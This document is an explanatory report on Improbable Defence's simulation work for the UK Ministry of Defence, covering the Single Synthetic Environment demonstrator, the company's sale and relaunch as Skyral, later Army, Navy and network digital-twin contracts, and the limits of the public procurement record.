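# Improbable Defence, the UK Ministry of Defence and the Single Synthetic Environment

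## What is a synthetic environment, and who was Improbable Defence?

Improbable Defence was the military arm of Improbable, a London company that began by making software for very large online games. From 2019 it built simulated worlds for the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD), starting with a demonstrator called the Single Synthetic Environment. Improbable sold the business in 2023, and it now trades as Skyral. Much of the public record consists of company announcements, so the source of each claim matters.

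A synthetic environment is a computer-simulated world in which military staff train, plan or test ideas. A headquarters might use one to move a simulated brigade through a simulated city and find out which bridge its supply lorries will block. *The Defence Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Office (DMSO) Blueprint* (2025) adopts NATO's definitions, in which a model represents a system or process, a simulation runs that model over time, and a synthetic environment represents the real world so that several players can interact inside it. In practice, a synthetic environment usually consists of many models running together, for terrain, weather, vehicles and sometimes civilians.

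A wargame is an activity that may or may not involve a computer. Strategic Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024) describes wargames as scenario-based models of warfare in which players' decisions and events affect each other. *Dstl launches new strategic communications wargame* (Fessey, 2026) describes a recent example, a game about strategic communications that is based on a real incident and that the MoD's research laboratory is distributing across the ministry and to 15 NATO countries.

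Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) training combines real troops, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in one exercise. A tank crew on Salisbury Plain could fight alongside a pilot in a simulator a hundred miles away, against an enemy battalion that exists only in software.

A digital twin is a model of a particular real system, updated with data from that system and used to test changes to it. A twin of a naval base's fuel supply, for instance, would take in current stock levels and let planners see what would happen if a pipeline failed. The term is used more loosely than the other three. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 939 Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023) lists digital twins among its subjects without defining them, so companies have some freedom in what they sell as digital twins.

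### Why the simulators did not fit together

Armed forces tend to buy simulators separately for each job. A flight simulator comes with an aircraft, a gunnery trainer comes with a tank, and a system for training headquarters staff is bought under another contract. Each supplier builds its own map of the ground and its own library of vehicles, often in its own file format, which causes problems when someone tries to connect two simulators. If a ridge is ten metres lower in one simulator than in the other, a tank crew that thinks it is hidden may be in plain view of a helicopter, and both crews learn the wrong lesson.

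Partial remedies have existed for decades. One is the High Level Architecture, a standard that lets separate simulations exchange data while they run. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence M&S Standards Profile* affirmed it as the preferred protocol in 2015. Linked simulators also need to use the same code numbers for the same objects, or a tank in one may appear as a lorry in the other. But shared message formats don't solve the problem of the ridge, which requires both systems to use the same terrain data.

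The MoD has been trying to impose this kind of order since 2010. According to the Defence Modelling & Simulation Office, the MoD set up a training infrastructure programme that year, replaced it in 2012, adopted a "coherence" approach in 2017 and created the office itself in 2022. The office concedes in its blueprint that guidance alone has not been enough. In 2025 the MoD had a shared repository of terrain, 3D models and software, but the office reported that nobody maintained the contents or had formally accepted them for use.

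Part of the difficulty is organisational. The 2023 policy lets the land, air and maritime domains each choose their own simulation architecture, on the grounds that no single architecture suits them all, but it requires everyone to reuse the same authoritative data. It treats any new system as non-compliant until a specialist in the relevant service shows otherwise. At the end of 2023, though, the Army had given that job to officers with other duties, and the Royal Navy had not yet created the post.

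A single environment was meant to solve this problem. If the MoD built its terrain, data and models once and kept them in one shared world, a pilot, a logistics planner and a cyber specialist could all work on the same situation, and the ministry would stop paying several suppliers to model the same terrain. This is more ambitious than the 2023 policy, under which several architectures would only share common data. People use "single" for both, so the difference is easy to miss.

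### Who was who in the MoD

Strategic Command, which sponsored the demonstrator, ran functions that serve all the armed forces, from digital networks to medical services. UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025), a ministerial statement of 1 July, announced that the command would become the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. It would lead the cyber domain and be responsible for intelligence, special forces, deployed medical care and the headquarters that runs overseas operations. The new command was formally established on 1 September, according to Cyber & Specialist Operations Command (2025).

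Defence Digital was the MoD's information technology organisation. It was part of Strategic Command when Improbable won its contracts, and is now called National Armaments Digital and Data. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the MoD's research agency and has about 4,800 staff, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. It leads the ministry's simulation research and runs tabletop and computer wargames.

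Dstl and the former Defence Digital now belong to the UK Ministry of Defence's National Armaments Director Group, formed in March 2025 to bring procurement, research and support under one head. The command that sponsored the idea of a single environment and the organisation that delivers common simulation tools were once under the same commander, but as a result they now report to different parts of the ministry.

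### From online games to defence

Herman Narula and Rob Whitehead, who had met as computer science students at Cambridge, founded Improbable in 2012 with Peter Lipka, a graduate of Imperial College London. They wanted to remove the limit on how many players could share an online game's world. A conventional multiplayer game runs each copy of its world on one server. When the server fills up, the operator opens another copy, and players in different copies never meet.

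Improbable built SpatialOS, a platform that spread one simulated world over many computers. It treated the world as a collection of entities, such as people, trees and vehicles, each with properties such as position or health. Separate programs, which Improbable called workers, each had authority over some of those properties for some of the entities. When an entity moved from one area to another, authority over it could pass to another worker, ideally without the player noticing. If an area became crowded, the platform could assign more workers to it.

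This design is attractive for defence because a city with hundreds of thousands of simulated inhabitants may be too much for one machine. Different workers can also update different properties, so a model of the power grid and a model of civilian movement, written by different people, can in principle act on the same city. The drawback is that all these programs have to stay consistent with one another, and communication between machines takes time. Spreading a simulation over more computers also does not make its models more realistic.

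The American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $20 million funding round for Improbable in 2015. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a $502 million round in May 2017, without taking control, and the Chinese games company NetEase invested $100 million in 2018 at a valuation above $2 billion. Improbable had less success with games, and developers cancelled several SpatialOS titles in 2019.

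Improbable dates its defence business to 2018, although it had already won a wargaming contract from the US Army in 2016. Joe Robinson led the unit as chief executive through the Single Synthetic Environment demonstrator and the MoD contracts that followed. By 2022 the unit had its own software platform, Skyral, and an American subsidiary. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2022) names Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, as chair of the subsidiary's board and Christine Fox, a former acting deputy defense secretary, as a member.

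By then the parent company was moving away from defence and towards virtual worlds, then popularly called the metaverse. In October 2021 Improbable had presented new technology for gathering thousands of people in one virtual space, and in April 2022 it announced MSquared, a network of linked virtual worlds, with $150 million in funding, some of it from cryptocurrency investors. Defence was still technically relevant to this plan. Improbable told Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, that Skyral shared its base with the metaverse technology and added many components of its own. But the group had lost £149 million in 2021, according to Army Technology, and was looking for things to cut.

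### Closure in America, sale in Britain

The American subsidiary closed first. Its president, Caitlin Dohrman, wrote to customers on 7 December 2022, and the news became public two days later when employees began posting about their departure, according to Shephard's *Improbable closes US defence business*. Days earlier, the company had been demonstrating Skyral at a large training and simulation conference.

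Dohrman and the parent company gave different reasons. Her letter, which Defense One quoted, mainly blamed the cryptocurrency market and the collapse of the exchange FTX, to which some of Improbable's investors and metaverse customers were heavily exposed. Improbable's spokeswoman, Marine Boulot, cited difficult economic conditions and the aim of making the defence business profitable sooner. Breaking Defense's *Military metaverse firm Improbable shuts down US defense arm* (2022) reports her saying that the American office was a relatively small part of the unit and that the company remained committed to the defence market. The two explanations are compatible, since a loss-making company that had been raising money from blockchain firms would have had good reason to cut costs when that money looked doubtful.

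The claim that the closure was a small matter is harder to accept. Sifted reported about 95 redundancies in the defence team in December, and about 70 people moved to the new owners six months later. If few others left in between, Improbable had cut more than half of the unit. Either the American office was larger than Boulot suggested, or many of the people cut worked in Britain.

Improbable also said at the time that defence was the only part of the company not yet making a profit. Tech.eu's *Charting a course to profitability, Improbable looking at layoffs* (2022) quotes a company representative who expected the unit to be profitable early in 2023. A spokesperson later told Army Technology that a restructuring before the sale was intended to make the unit profitable, but this does not confirm that it became so.

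In late March 2023, less than four months after Boulot's assurance, reports appeared that Improbable was talking to possible buyers. The company confirmed the talks to Sifted and said it had "made no mystery" of looking for the best path for defence while it concentrated on the metaverse. A former member of the defence team thought the American contractor Raytheon was the natural buyer, since Improbable was already in a Raytheon-led team pursuing the British Army's collective training programme. Raytheon did not buy the business, but Skyral stayed in the team, which has since won the contract.

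On 5 June 2023 Improbable (2023) announced that it had agreed terms with buyers for the defence unit. NOIA Capital, a Luxembourg firm that invests for several wealthy families, led the buyers, and Kingsway also took part. Around 70 engineers and modellers would transfer, along with the MoD contracts and the Skyral platform. The parties did not disclose the price. Lipka said the business was on its way to becoming one of the first new prime contractors in Britain in decades.

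The announcement said the sale still needed customary government approvals, which the parties expected to take three to six months. It did not name the law involved, but this was most likely the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to notify the government before taking control of companies in sensitive sectors such as defence. Ministers publish orders that block a deal or attach conditions to it, but they do not routinely publish unconditional approvals, and no public notice of approval for this sale is known.

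Companies House's *Company Overview for SKYRAL GROUP LIMITED (14948583)* gives an incorporation date of 20 June 2023, two weeks after the announcement. The new company filed dormant accounts up to 31 October and trading accounts from the next day, according to the summary in Endole's *Skyral Group Limited*. This suggests the handover happened around the start of November, within the expected period.

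The company relaunched before the end of the year as Skyral, until then the name of a piece of software. *Second chances?* (Ebbutt, 2023) describes an event at which Robinson, still chief executive, presented the renamed company and Sir Alex Younger, a former head of the Secret Intelligence Service, spoke about analysts overwhelmed by information. Its products kept the name too: Skyral Core for the underlying simulation technology, Skyral Phantom for planning and Skyral Mirror for digital twins. Robinson also wanted to sell outside defence, for work on infrastructure and supply chains.

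In its first 14 months of trading, to the end of 2024, the group had a turnover of £14.77 million and 83 employees, so it had grown a little since the sale. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by £1.8 million. Lenders registered security over the group's assets twice in May 2025.

It is harder to establish who owns the business now. Endole lists one shareholder and one registered controller for Skyral Group Limited. That would fit a holding company for the NOIA investors, but it does not prove that they still own the business or show how much each holds. Nick Blair, named as incoming chairman in the 2023 announcement, was still a director in early 2026. Robinson left the group's board in March 2025, but Endole's *Skyral Defence Limited* still listed him as a director of the subsidiary in February 2026.

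## What did the Single Synthetic Environment demonstrator do?

The Single Synthetic Environment (SSE) demonstrator was a trial system for operational planning and decision support. Strategic Command wanted to see whether a headquarters could test its plans in a simulated world before carrying them out. Work began in May 2019, according to Halldale's *Improbable Secures Pathfinder Technology Demonstrator Contract with British Army*, and the first contract ran for twelve months.

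By the end of that contract the project had a prototype. Improbable's announcement, published in Halldale's *Developing SSE Technology Demonstrator for UK Strategic Command* (2020), describes a detailed simulation of "a part of the real world". It modelled sea, land and air, with aspects of space, cyber and the information environment. The last is the military term for news, social media and other influences on what people believe. Improbable did not name the part of the world or explain what "aspects" meant. For space, the word could mean satellite orbits or satellite jamming.

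In August 2020 the Financial Times reported that the MoD wanted to fast-track a digital replica of the whole country to test its resilience to pandemics, natural disasters and attacks by hostile states. According to a summary of the article in the blog post *digital twins in wargaming and beyond* (2020), the ministry also hoped eventually to simulate likely conflict zones. Joe Robinson, who ran Improbable's defence business, described a longer-term aim of letting governments test their choices in a virtual world first. These were ambitions, and the prototype Improbable described three months later was more modest.

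On 12 November 2020, Improbable announced a second-year contract to turn the prototype into a cloud-based tool for planners. The first contract began in May 2019 and was for twelve months, so it should have ended around May 2020, about six months before the announcement. The first phase may have overrun, or the second may have started well before the company announced it.

### How the data and models fit together

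The simulated world starts from data that describe its initial state, such as where the power lines run and how many people live in a district. The Financial Times summary lists maps of terrain and critical infrastructure, overlaid with fuel, power and water supplies, telecoms networks and weather. In an interview with Lye in *Training and simulation*, Robinson added social media, health data, population figures and mobile phone network data. He was describing the company's platform in general, so the demonstrator may not have used all of these.

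Some of the data would come from text. Adarga, a British artificial intelligence company, joined the project for its second year to supply what it called Event Detection. Software of this type searches large numbers of documents, such as news reports, for descriptions of events and records what happened, where and when in a form that another program can use. In an announcement published by the trade body ADS Group, Adarga said its software would identify and locate "mission critical events in real time", but it gave no error rates. Error rates matter here because such software can count one explosion reported by three newspapers as three explosions, or record a false rumour as fact.

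As well as data, the simulation needs models, which determine how things change, such as how fast a lorry moves on a wet road or how long a phone mast keeps working after the mains fails. Improbable wanted to take these from companies, universities and government bodies instead of writing them all itself. Its main partner was CAE, a Canadian company best known for flight simulators, which helped to set up the project and build the prototype. Shephard Media's *CAE maintains involvement with evolving SSE Technology Demonstrator* reports that Improbable gave CAE a further subcontract on 23 November 2020. Neither company has said which parts of the prototype CAE built.

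Improbable adapted SpatialOS, its games platform, to run all these models in one world. It published little about the adaptation, but if the platform still divided authority over properties among the models as SpatialOS did, one model could affect another without a direct link. For example, a power model could mark a substation as dead, and a telecoms model could read that change and switch the nearby phone masts to battery.

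The makers of the two models still have to agree on what the shared properties mean, which is most of the work. A power model may represent substations and update every second, while a population model represents city districts and updates every hour. Someone has to decide which substations serve which districts and how the population model should treat a twenty-minute power cut. If the power model reports a substation's voltage but the population model accepts only "on" or "off", someone also has to choose the threshold. A poor choice can spoil the combined result even if both models are sound.

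Improbable's sales material suggests that this work was not automatic. In a brochure from 2021 or later, which Microsoft hosted online, the company claimed that its platform handled the underlying IT and let old and new software run side by side, but it also sold "content integration and verification" as a service. The wider field had no ready-made solution either. Geddes, a science and technology manager at a US Army simulation centre, describes a later American project that traces cause and effect in both directions between physical, information and cyber events. The project's plans still included asking the industry's standards body to develop a common format for some of this data.

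Once the models are connected, a planner can run the simulation forward in time. Robinson told the defence publisher Mönch (2022) that simulating a week could take hours or minutes. Staff could therefore test several plans before choosing one, and test again as news came in during the operation.

*‘Game Out’ Decision Making* (Harper, 2020), an essay urging NATO to adopt an SSE, gives the fullest account of what users would see. Air Marshal Sir Christopher Harper, a former director general of NATO's International Military Staff, was an adviser to Improbable when he wrote it. He said an analyst might work with graphs and live data on a map, while a planning team might use a "course-of-action editor", a flat map on which several people build a plan together. Others could view the area from the air, play against a human opponent, or rehearse by walking through it in the first person. Harper used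 the British project as an example of what an SSE could offer, but he did not say which of these views the prototype had.

### A worked illustration

Neither Improbable nor the MoD appears to have published a worked example, so this example and its numbers are invented. A headquarters is planning to send a relief convoy from a port to an inland town. The coast road takes two hours when it is clear, and a mountain road takes six. The port city has 100,000 households. Overnight, saboteurs blow up one of the city's substations.

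Event detection software finds reports of the explosion, an analyst confirms them, and the substation fails in the simulation. The power model cuts off several districts. The telecoms model runs the phone masts there on batteries for a few hours and then shuts them down. The population model estimates how many households in the districts without power or phone signal will leave by car. The traffic model puts those cars on the coast road, which can carry 1,500 an hour, and the planner sees a queue on the map with the convoy at the back of it.

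If 5% of households leave, 5,000 cars are ahead of the convoy on the coast road. They take three hours and twenty minutes to clear, so the convoy arrives after five hours and twenty minutes, which is still faster than taking the mountain road. If 10% leave, the coast road takes eight hours and forty minutes, and the mountain road is much faster. The two routes take the same time when 6% leave.

The planner can change the plan and run it again, perhaps sending generators to the phone masts first to see whether fewer people flee. This is an advantage over a paper map, where nobody might connect a substation with a convoy. But the choice of road depends almost entirely on the share of households that the population model predicts will leave. If the model can only narrow that share to between 3% and 15%, the coast road is a gamble, and the planner needs to see the range rather than a single queue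 on the map.

### The joint team and the price

Strategic Command placed military staff alongside Improbable's engineers in one project team. They used an agile method, in which a team builds a small piece, shows it to the people who will use it, and changes it before building the next. This makes sense for a planning tool because engineers may not know what staff officers need.

According to the November announcement, the arrangement also let Strategic Command "ensure and review the success of the trial" while it sounded out the rest of the industry about a possible full programme. Strategic Command was therefore judging a demonstrator it had helped to build. This is fairly common with demonstrators, but it makes an independent assessment more valuable, and nobody appears to have published one.

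The contract's value is unconfirmed. Wikipedia gives £11.5 million but cites no source, and no official notice of the contract has been found. The MoD publishes monthly lists of its payments over £25,000 with the supplier's name, but these could provide only a partial check because the descriptions are often vague. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD’s spending over £25,000 for October 2020* (2021) describes a £53 million payment to a BAE Systems shipbuilding company only as for a military equipment asset under construction. Improbable also had a contract with the Army from June 2020, so a payment after that date might belong to either project. The companies did not disclose the value of CAE's subcontract.

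### What Improbable showed and what it only announced

There is little reason to doubt that the prototype existed. Strategic Command paid for a second year, and CAE described its own part in the work. In Adarga's announcement, Major General Jim Morris, the command's director of joint warfare, praised the project's openness, saying that combining inputs from many partners would encourage competition and innovation. He did not comment on whether the simulation's results were good.

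The companies made bolder claims. Andrew Naismith, managing director of CAE UK, said the project was demonstrating technologies that could "replicate the scale and complexity of the real world". But neither company published the number of simulated people, the size of the area or the number of models running at once. Harper wrote that an SSE could support hundreds or even thousands of users at the same time. Improbable's brochure gives thousands of users as an aim of the Army's training programme. There is no public evidence that the Strategic Command demonstrator ever had that many.

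There is even less evidence about the second year. In November 2020, the planning tool and Adarga's event detection had been planned but not delivered. The brochure later listed the demonstrator as an example of "successful delivery", which suggests that Improbable supplied what the contract required. That listing does not show that planners used the tool for a real decision, or that their plans improved.

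The strongest evidence that the work had lasting value is that the MoD kept using the platform. It chose Improbable to build a digital twin of its communications network, and Halldale's *Improbable Defence and National Security Wins Digital Twin Contract from UK MOD* reports that the twin would run on the platform developed with Strategic Command. This supports the claim that the software could serve more than one purpose. It is weaker evidence for the demonstrator's models of society, because engineers can check a model of a communications network against the network itself, which is harder to do with a model of society.

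In the 2022 interview Mönch also printed an extract from a June 2021 impact assessment by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. It put the indirect benefits of an SSE platform for the MoD at roughly £1 billion to £1.47 billion, from sources including more use of synthetic training and better planning. This is a forecast of possible gains from a more realistic and efficient environment, and it cannot be evidence that the environment is realistic because it assumes so.

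### Why a population is harder to validate than a radar

Validating a model means checking that it matches reality closely enough for its intended use. Validating a radar model is expensive but straightforward. Engineers fly an aircraft of known size towards the radar, record the distance at which it appears on the screen, and compare that with the model's result. If they dispute the answer, they can repeat the flight. A model of vehicle movement can be checked in a similar way, by timing a loaded lorry over a measured course.

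Nobody can repeatedly black out a city to count how many people leave. The few real blackouts differ in weather, politics and how much people trust their government, so a model that fits one may fail on another. Several explanations may also fit the same event equally well. People might have fled because they lost their phone signal or because they saw their neighbours packing, and sending generators to the phone masts would help only in the first case.

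Opinion is even harder, because nobody can observe it directly. Surveys are difficult to run in a war zone, and social media overrepresents the people who post. People also react to what a government does and says, so a warning based on the model can change the opinions being modelled.

Joining the models makes the problem worse, because an error in one becomes an input to the next. Even if the power, telecoms, population and traffic models in the example had each passed their own tests, they would still need testing together.

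Critics raised part of this problem early on. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, was quoted on the likely effects of a pandemic in the Financial Times article *Covid-19 crisis accelerates UK military's push into virtual war gaming* (2020). It said that anyone who wants to simulate the collapse of a society needs more than software, because "you have to have the details on what would happen". Connecting many models of public panic on one platform does not supply knowledge of how the public panics.

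Robinson told Lye that the defence platform combined models and data "in a scientifically rigorous way", but he did not describe the checks that made it so. He told Mönch that a synthetic environment "doesn't predict the future" but can reveal the likely consequences of an action. The distinction is not very firm, since a statement about likely consequences is a probabilistic prediction. Harper had called an SSE "probabilistically predictive", but he also cautioned that it was no "magic box" and would not make decisions for people.

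A better argument for using a model is that planners already make assumptions about how civilians will behave, usually without writing them down, and a model at least lets colleagues see and challenge those assumptions. A comparison between two plans can also be sound when the absolute numbers are wrong, if the error affects both plans equally. In the convoy example it does not, because only the coast road fills with cars.

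This matters more because the companies were partly selling confidence. In its announcement, Adarga promised that decision-makers could assess probable consequences with far greater confidence, and Harper hoped that an SSE would give NATO's leaders the confidence to act fast. More confidence is useful only if the forecasts are reliable enough to justify it. Harper proposed to stress-test a proof of concept in demanding, high-level exercises before NATO put it into service. Such exercises would show whether commanders could use the tool under pressure and whether it helped them to agree, but not whether its simulated civilians behaved like real ones, because the civilians in an exercise are simulated too.

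## What else did Britain and its allies buy, and what do the public records show?

After the Single Synthetic Environment contract, five more pieces of British government work became public between August 2020 and December 2023. The company gave a figure for only one of them, and that figure also covers commercial clients.

| Made public | Customer | Purpose | Value | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
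| August 2020 | British Army | Test a simulated world for training whole units | Not published | Company announcement with a quotation from the Army |
| October 2021 | Defence Digital | Digital twin of the MoD's communications network | "Multimillions" of pounds, unconfirmed | Company announcement and trade press |
| June 2022 | Royal Navy | Explore a planning tool for maritime operations | Not published | Company announcement |
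| October 2022 | Defence Digital | Put the platform on the MoD's software development service | No contract mentioned | Trade press |
| December 2023 | British government and commercial clients | Planning, training, mission rehearsal and digital twins | Up to $36 million in total | Company statement in the trade press |

### The Army's training pathfinder

The Army contract was a pathfinder, a small project that tests what is technically possible before the customer commits to a large one. According to the company's announcement in Defence Online, the Army and Improbable would explore how realistic and large a simulated training world could be, and how well it could work with other systems. The results would inform the Collective Training Transformation Programme (CTTP), the Army's plan to change how it trains whole units together. Major General Bobby Walton-Knight, the programme's director,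 wanted an immersive but cost-efficient environment for everything from national resilience to war.

The Army also called its eventual goal a single synthetic environment. It would join live, virtual and constructive training, and Improbable described it as "complementary" to Strategic Command's demonstrator. So by the summer of 2020, the MoD was exploring one such environment for planning and another for training.

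Robinson told Lye that one platform would power both. He also saw a benefit in connecting them, because operational planners could use data on how soldiers performed in training. They might learn, for instance, that companies in the simulator usually need two hours to clear a village when the plan allows one. This finding would be useful only if the simulated village were about as hard to clear as a real one.

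According to Robinson, the pathfinder was due to run from June 2020 to July 2021. Shephard Media's *Improbable continues to build UK synthetic environment* also dates the award to the summer of 2020. The unsourced online account that gives a price for the Strategic Command contract also lists a £2.3 million Army contract, which it dates to 2019. If this was the pathfinder, the date is wrong, and no earlier contract with the British Army is known. The amount is plausible for a software trial of about a year, but unconfirmed.

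Improbable's pathfinder does not seem to have settled the technical question. In June 2022 the Army hired Hadean, another London simulation company, to build a demonstrator for the same programme. Contracts Finder's *Provision of a Hadean Cloud Distributed Simulation Capability Demonstrator* (2022), a notice in the government's contracts database, gives the price as £354,007.44 and the term as nine months. The Army wanted to know whether cloud computing would let it run larger simulations with people taking part remotely. It may have doubted Improbable's results, or just wanted evidence from a second supplier before writing its requirements. It also arranged an independent technical evaluation of Hadean's demonstrator, but no such evaluation of Improbable's pathfinder is known.

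### A twin of the ministry's network

On 18 October 2021 Improbable announced that it would build a digital twin of the MoD's global IT and communications network. Defence Digital wanted help running the existing network and planning its replacement. According to Ebbutt's *Digital Twin network selected for UK MoD's IT infrastructure*, the contract would last two years and followed two ten-week pilots. The value was undisclosed, but Ebbutt put it at "multimillions" of pounds without naming a source. The pilots let Defence Digital see working software before it committed to two years, though nobody has published the pilots' results.

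Improbable had done similar work before. According to Bloomberg's *Startup With U.S., U.K. Defense Links Backs Founder Behind Xbox’s Halo Franchise* (2018), the UK government used SpatialOS in early 2016 to simulate "every node on the internet" and see how a large cyberattack or natural disaster would affect traffic. "Every node" presumably meant the equipment that routes traffic, not every phone and laptop. Bloomberg did not name the department or give a price.

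Neither Improbable nor the MoD has publicly explained how the twin works, but engineers generally build a network twin from an inventory of the routers, the links, each link's capacity and the rules for routing traffic. They add measurements of the traffic between each pair of sites at different hours, then check the twin by simulating a past day. If the twin puts 3 gigabits per second on a link that actually carried 5, the inventory is missing something, perhaps a connection that nobody recorded. The twin is useful for testing changes only once its calculated loads match the measured ones.

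Suppose, with invented numbers, that two links join a base to a data centre. The main link can carry 10 gigabits per second and the backup 4, and the base's traffic peaks at 3. Defence Digital wants to move the base's files to the data centre, which will add 2 gigabits per second at the busiest hour. Engineers make the change in the twin and replay the traffic. The main link can carry the new peak of 5, but when they switch it off in the twin, the backup is overloaded. The change would have left the base without a backup able to carry its peak traffic, and probably nobody would have noticed until a cable broke.

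An engineer could find this fault by hand, but a network of 1,000 links has 499,500 possible pairs of failures, and nobody can switch off pairs of links on a working military network to see what happens. A twin can simulate all those failures overnight. It can also be used to compare several designs for a new network before the ministry pays for one, which is what Robinson meant when he told Ebbutt that "you can do the 'what ifs'" on the digital model.

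Robinson also said the twin would help predict future demand on the network and so support decisions about what to buy. This claim is harder to verify because demand will depend on how staff use services that do not exist yet, including the artificial intelligence and large-scale data analysis that Robinson expected the new network to support.

The two years would have ended around October 2023, close to when the business changed hands. There is no public account of what Improbable delivered or whether Defence Digital still uses it. Secrecy would be understandable, since a twin accurate enough to find the network's weak points would be just as useful to an attacker.

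The press has made the contract's value look clearer than it is. Army Technology described the contract and the Single Synthetic Environment as part of £300 million that the ministry was investing in digital transformation, and mentioned £132.4 million in contracts. Both figures are totals for the ministry and don't show how much of the money went to Improbable.

### The Navy, the Foundry and Skyral's new clients

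Improbable launched its Skyral platform on 30 June 2022 and announced a Royal Navy contract at the same time, according to *Improbable Defence continues growth with launch of Skyral platform and collaborative programme* (Valpolini, 2022). The project was called the Maritime Operational Decision Support Tool. The company said in *Improbable launches Skyral platform* (ADS, 2022) that the tool would take in data feeds and let commanders compare plans under different assumptions.

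The rest of the announcement describes something closer to a study than the finished product the name suggests. The work would concentrate on "mapping out where Synthetic Environments can be used in future", and Dominic Eade of VIMA, Improbable's partner, said it would explore how and where such a tool could help commanders. It is also unclear who held the contract. Improbable said the Navy had awarded the contract and that the work would go "through" VIMA. If VIMA was the Navy's contractor, Improbable was a subcontractor and would have received only part of the money.

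The announcement also says Improbable Defence has around 900 staff, but that must be roughly the size of the whole Improbable group. It mentions Myridian, a research partnership with modelling experts from British universities, but names no government customer for it.

The next report, in October 2022, concerned the Defence Digital Foundry, which the MoD had launched a month earlier to speed up software development across the armed forces. The Foundry's Defence DevSecOps Service gives military teams and their suppliers shared tools for writing, testing and releasing software. In DevSecOps, developers, security specialists and the people who run the software work together throughout, so they check security with each small change rather than in one long review at the end. The service packages each program in a container with everything it needs to run, so developers can move it between computer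 systems without rebuilding it.

UKAuthority's *Synthetic environment technology added to a new military foundry* (2022) reports that the MoD had "adopted" Improbable's platform for this service and that the company was helping to shape the service's future. It also lists Improbable among the partners who would use the Foundry's tools, so Improbable may have been selling to the service, using it to host and update its own software, or both. Even without payment, a place on the service would have been useful, because it could make later releases of Skyral quicker to approve and install.

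Skyral announced its largest contract figure in December 2023, after the sale. Ebbutt reported that the company had won several multi-year contracts worth up to $36 million, about £28 million at the time, from the British government and "global enterprise clients". Skyral did not name the clients or say how much of the total came from the government. "Up to" usually means that the sum includes options that customers may never take up. It is also unclear whether any of the contracts continued work that Improbable had begun.

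The group's turnover over its first 14 months was £14.77 million, about half the announced total. This makes the claim believable for contracts lasting several years, although the turnover may include other work. Robinson told Ebbutt that the platform was already supporting missions in different parts of the world. He said the company was concentrating on human behaviour in conflicts short of open war, using "some unique datasets" that he did not identify. This kind of modelling is the hardest to validate, and no customer has publicly confirmed how it used the results.

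### Missing notices and missing values

Web searches found no official notice of a contract with Improbable or Skyral, and no parliamentary answer that names either company. They also found no contract between the company and Dstl, for wargames or anything else. A direct search of the notice databases and the MoD's monthly spending files might still find one. That search would need to include the parent company's name, because Digital Marketplace, the government's catalogue of technology suppliers, lists the defence business under *IMPROBABLE WORLDS LIMITED*.

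Contract size does not explain the gap. The Army published Hadean's contract even though it was worth only about £354,000 and was awarded without competition. A contract worth several million pounds should be at least as likely to appear in the public records. Three other explanations are more likely.

Under a framework agreement, the government admits suppliers on standard terms, and departments then place orders with them, known as call-offs. The Digital Marketplace entry for Skyral Defence offers the company's services to the whole public sector, and the government's supplier page for the company lists it on a framework for tactical communications. Neither listing is a contract or guarantees any income. A call-off is a contract, but it can be hard to find because its notice may emphasise the framework and describe the work only vaguely. Departments do publish some call-offs with their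 prices. Contracts Finder (2024), for example, lists a £3 million order to i3Works for the core team of the MoD's Defence Synthetic Environment Programme.

Subcontracts are harder to trace. When the MoD hires a main contractor, the notice gives that contractor's name and the total price, but the companies below it can keep their shares of the contract private. CAE worked on the Strategic Command demonstrator as a subcontractor. Dstl buys some of its wargaming in a similar way. Contracts Finder (2021) describes an arrangement in which BAE Systems Corda, a consultancy within the defence company BAE Systems, assembles a group of suppliers to write software and run wargames. Dstl sends each new task to Corda, which prepares a proposal with its suppliers. There is no evidence that Improbable worked on any of these tasks, but if it had, a search for its name would probably have missed the work.

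The same problem affects the Army's 2026 training contract. The government's announcement, *AI battle lab to prepare British Army for modern warfare*, gives a total of £2 billion but no figure for Skyral. Skyral supplies the simulation platform, according to its own article published by techUK, *The front line has changed. Training must change with it* (2026).

The third explanation is redaction. The Freedom of Information Act lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it could harm defence, and Dstl has used this exemption to black out parts of a published document about machine learning for wargames. Ministers also withhold details from Parliament. In *Defence*, a written answer, defence minister Pollard (2025) cited national security for withholding some information about what several contracts worth over £500 million were for. None of those contracts was with Improbable. Redaction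 does not have to hide the total price, however. The Army blacked out parts of Hadean's pricing schedule but still published the total to the penny.

The Navy notice is most likely missing because the work was subcontracted, given VIMA's role, and security could well explain the silence about the network twin. The missing notice for the Army pathfinder is harder to explain. The same customer published Hadean's contract for a similar demonstrator two years later, and the pathfinder's existence was not secret, since Improbable had already announced it with a general's endorsement.

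### Work for American forces and NATO

The 2016 US Army contract is the one with the best evidence for its value. Bloomberg found it in a federal procurement database, which listed it at $5.8 million and classed it as "defense R&D" and "engineering development". Those labels suggest that the Army was paying to develop and test the technology rather than buying a finished wargame for its staff.

According to Bloomberg, the contract supplied most of Improbable's revenue up to May 2017. The company had sales of £7.8 million in the year to that month, and the contract's $5.8 million was worth about £4.6 million at the time. If the Army paid it all within that year, the contract provided nearly 60% of the company's sales. Even so, Narula told Bloomberg in 2018 that games remained the main focus and that the company would never match Google by concentrating on business customers.

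Improbable opened a Washington office to win more government work. In 2018 it hired Caitlin Dohrman, who later became president of its American subsidiary. She had spent seven years at the data-analysis company Palantir, where she was responsible for its national security products, according to CNAS's *Caitlin Dohrman*.

Most public information about the subsidiary's early work is marketing. Shephard Media's *I/ITSEC 2018* (2018), a report from a large training and simulation conference in Florida, describes Improbable as "supporting" the US Army's effort to build a synthetic training environment. A company can support a programme by showing its product to the people who run it, so the word does not establish that the Army had signed an agreement.

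At the same conference Improbable gave a demonstration with Bohemia Interactive Simulations, or BISim, whose VBS software many armies use for training. BISim (2018) reported more than 1.5 million simulated entities, including vehicles and computer-controlled characters, on terrain modelled on real places. This is reasonable evidence that SpatialOS could keep track of a very large number of objects at once. It is weak evidence of how well their behaviour was simulated, since a parked car and a soldier who takes cover under fire each count as one entity. Both companies also had products to sell, and no military customer is known to have paid for the demonstration.

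No later contract with the US armed forces is known, although USAspending, the federal government's public database of awards, may list one. The subsidiary could also have worked as a subcontractor to a larger American company, in which case the main award would be in that company's name.

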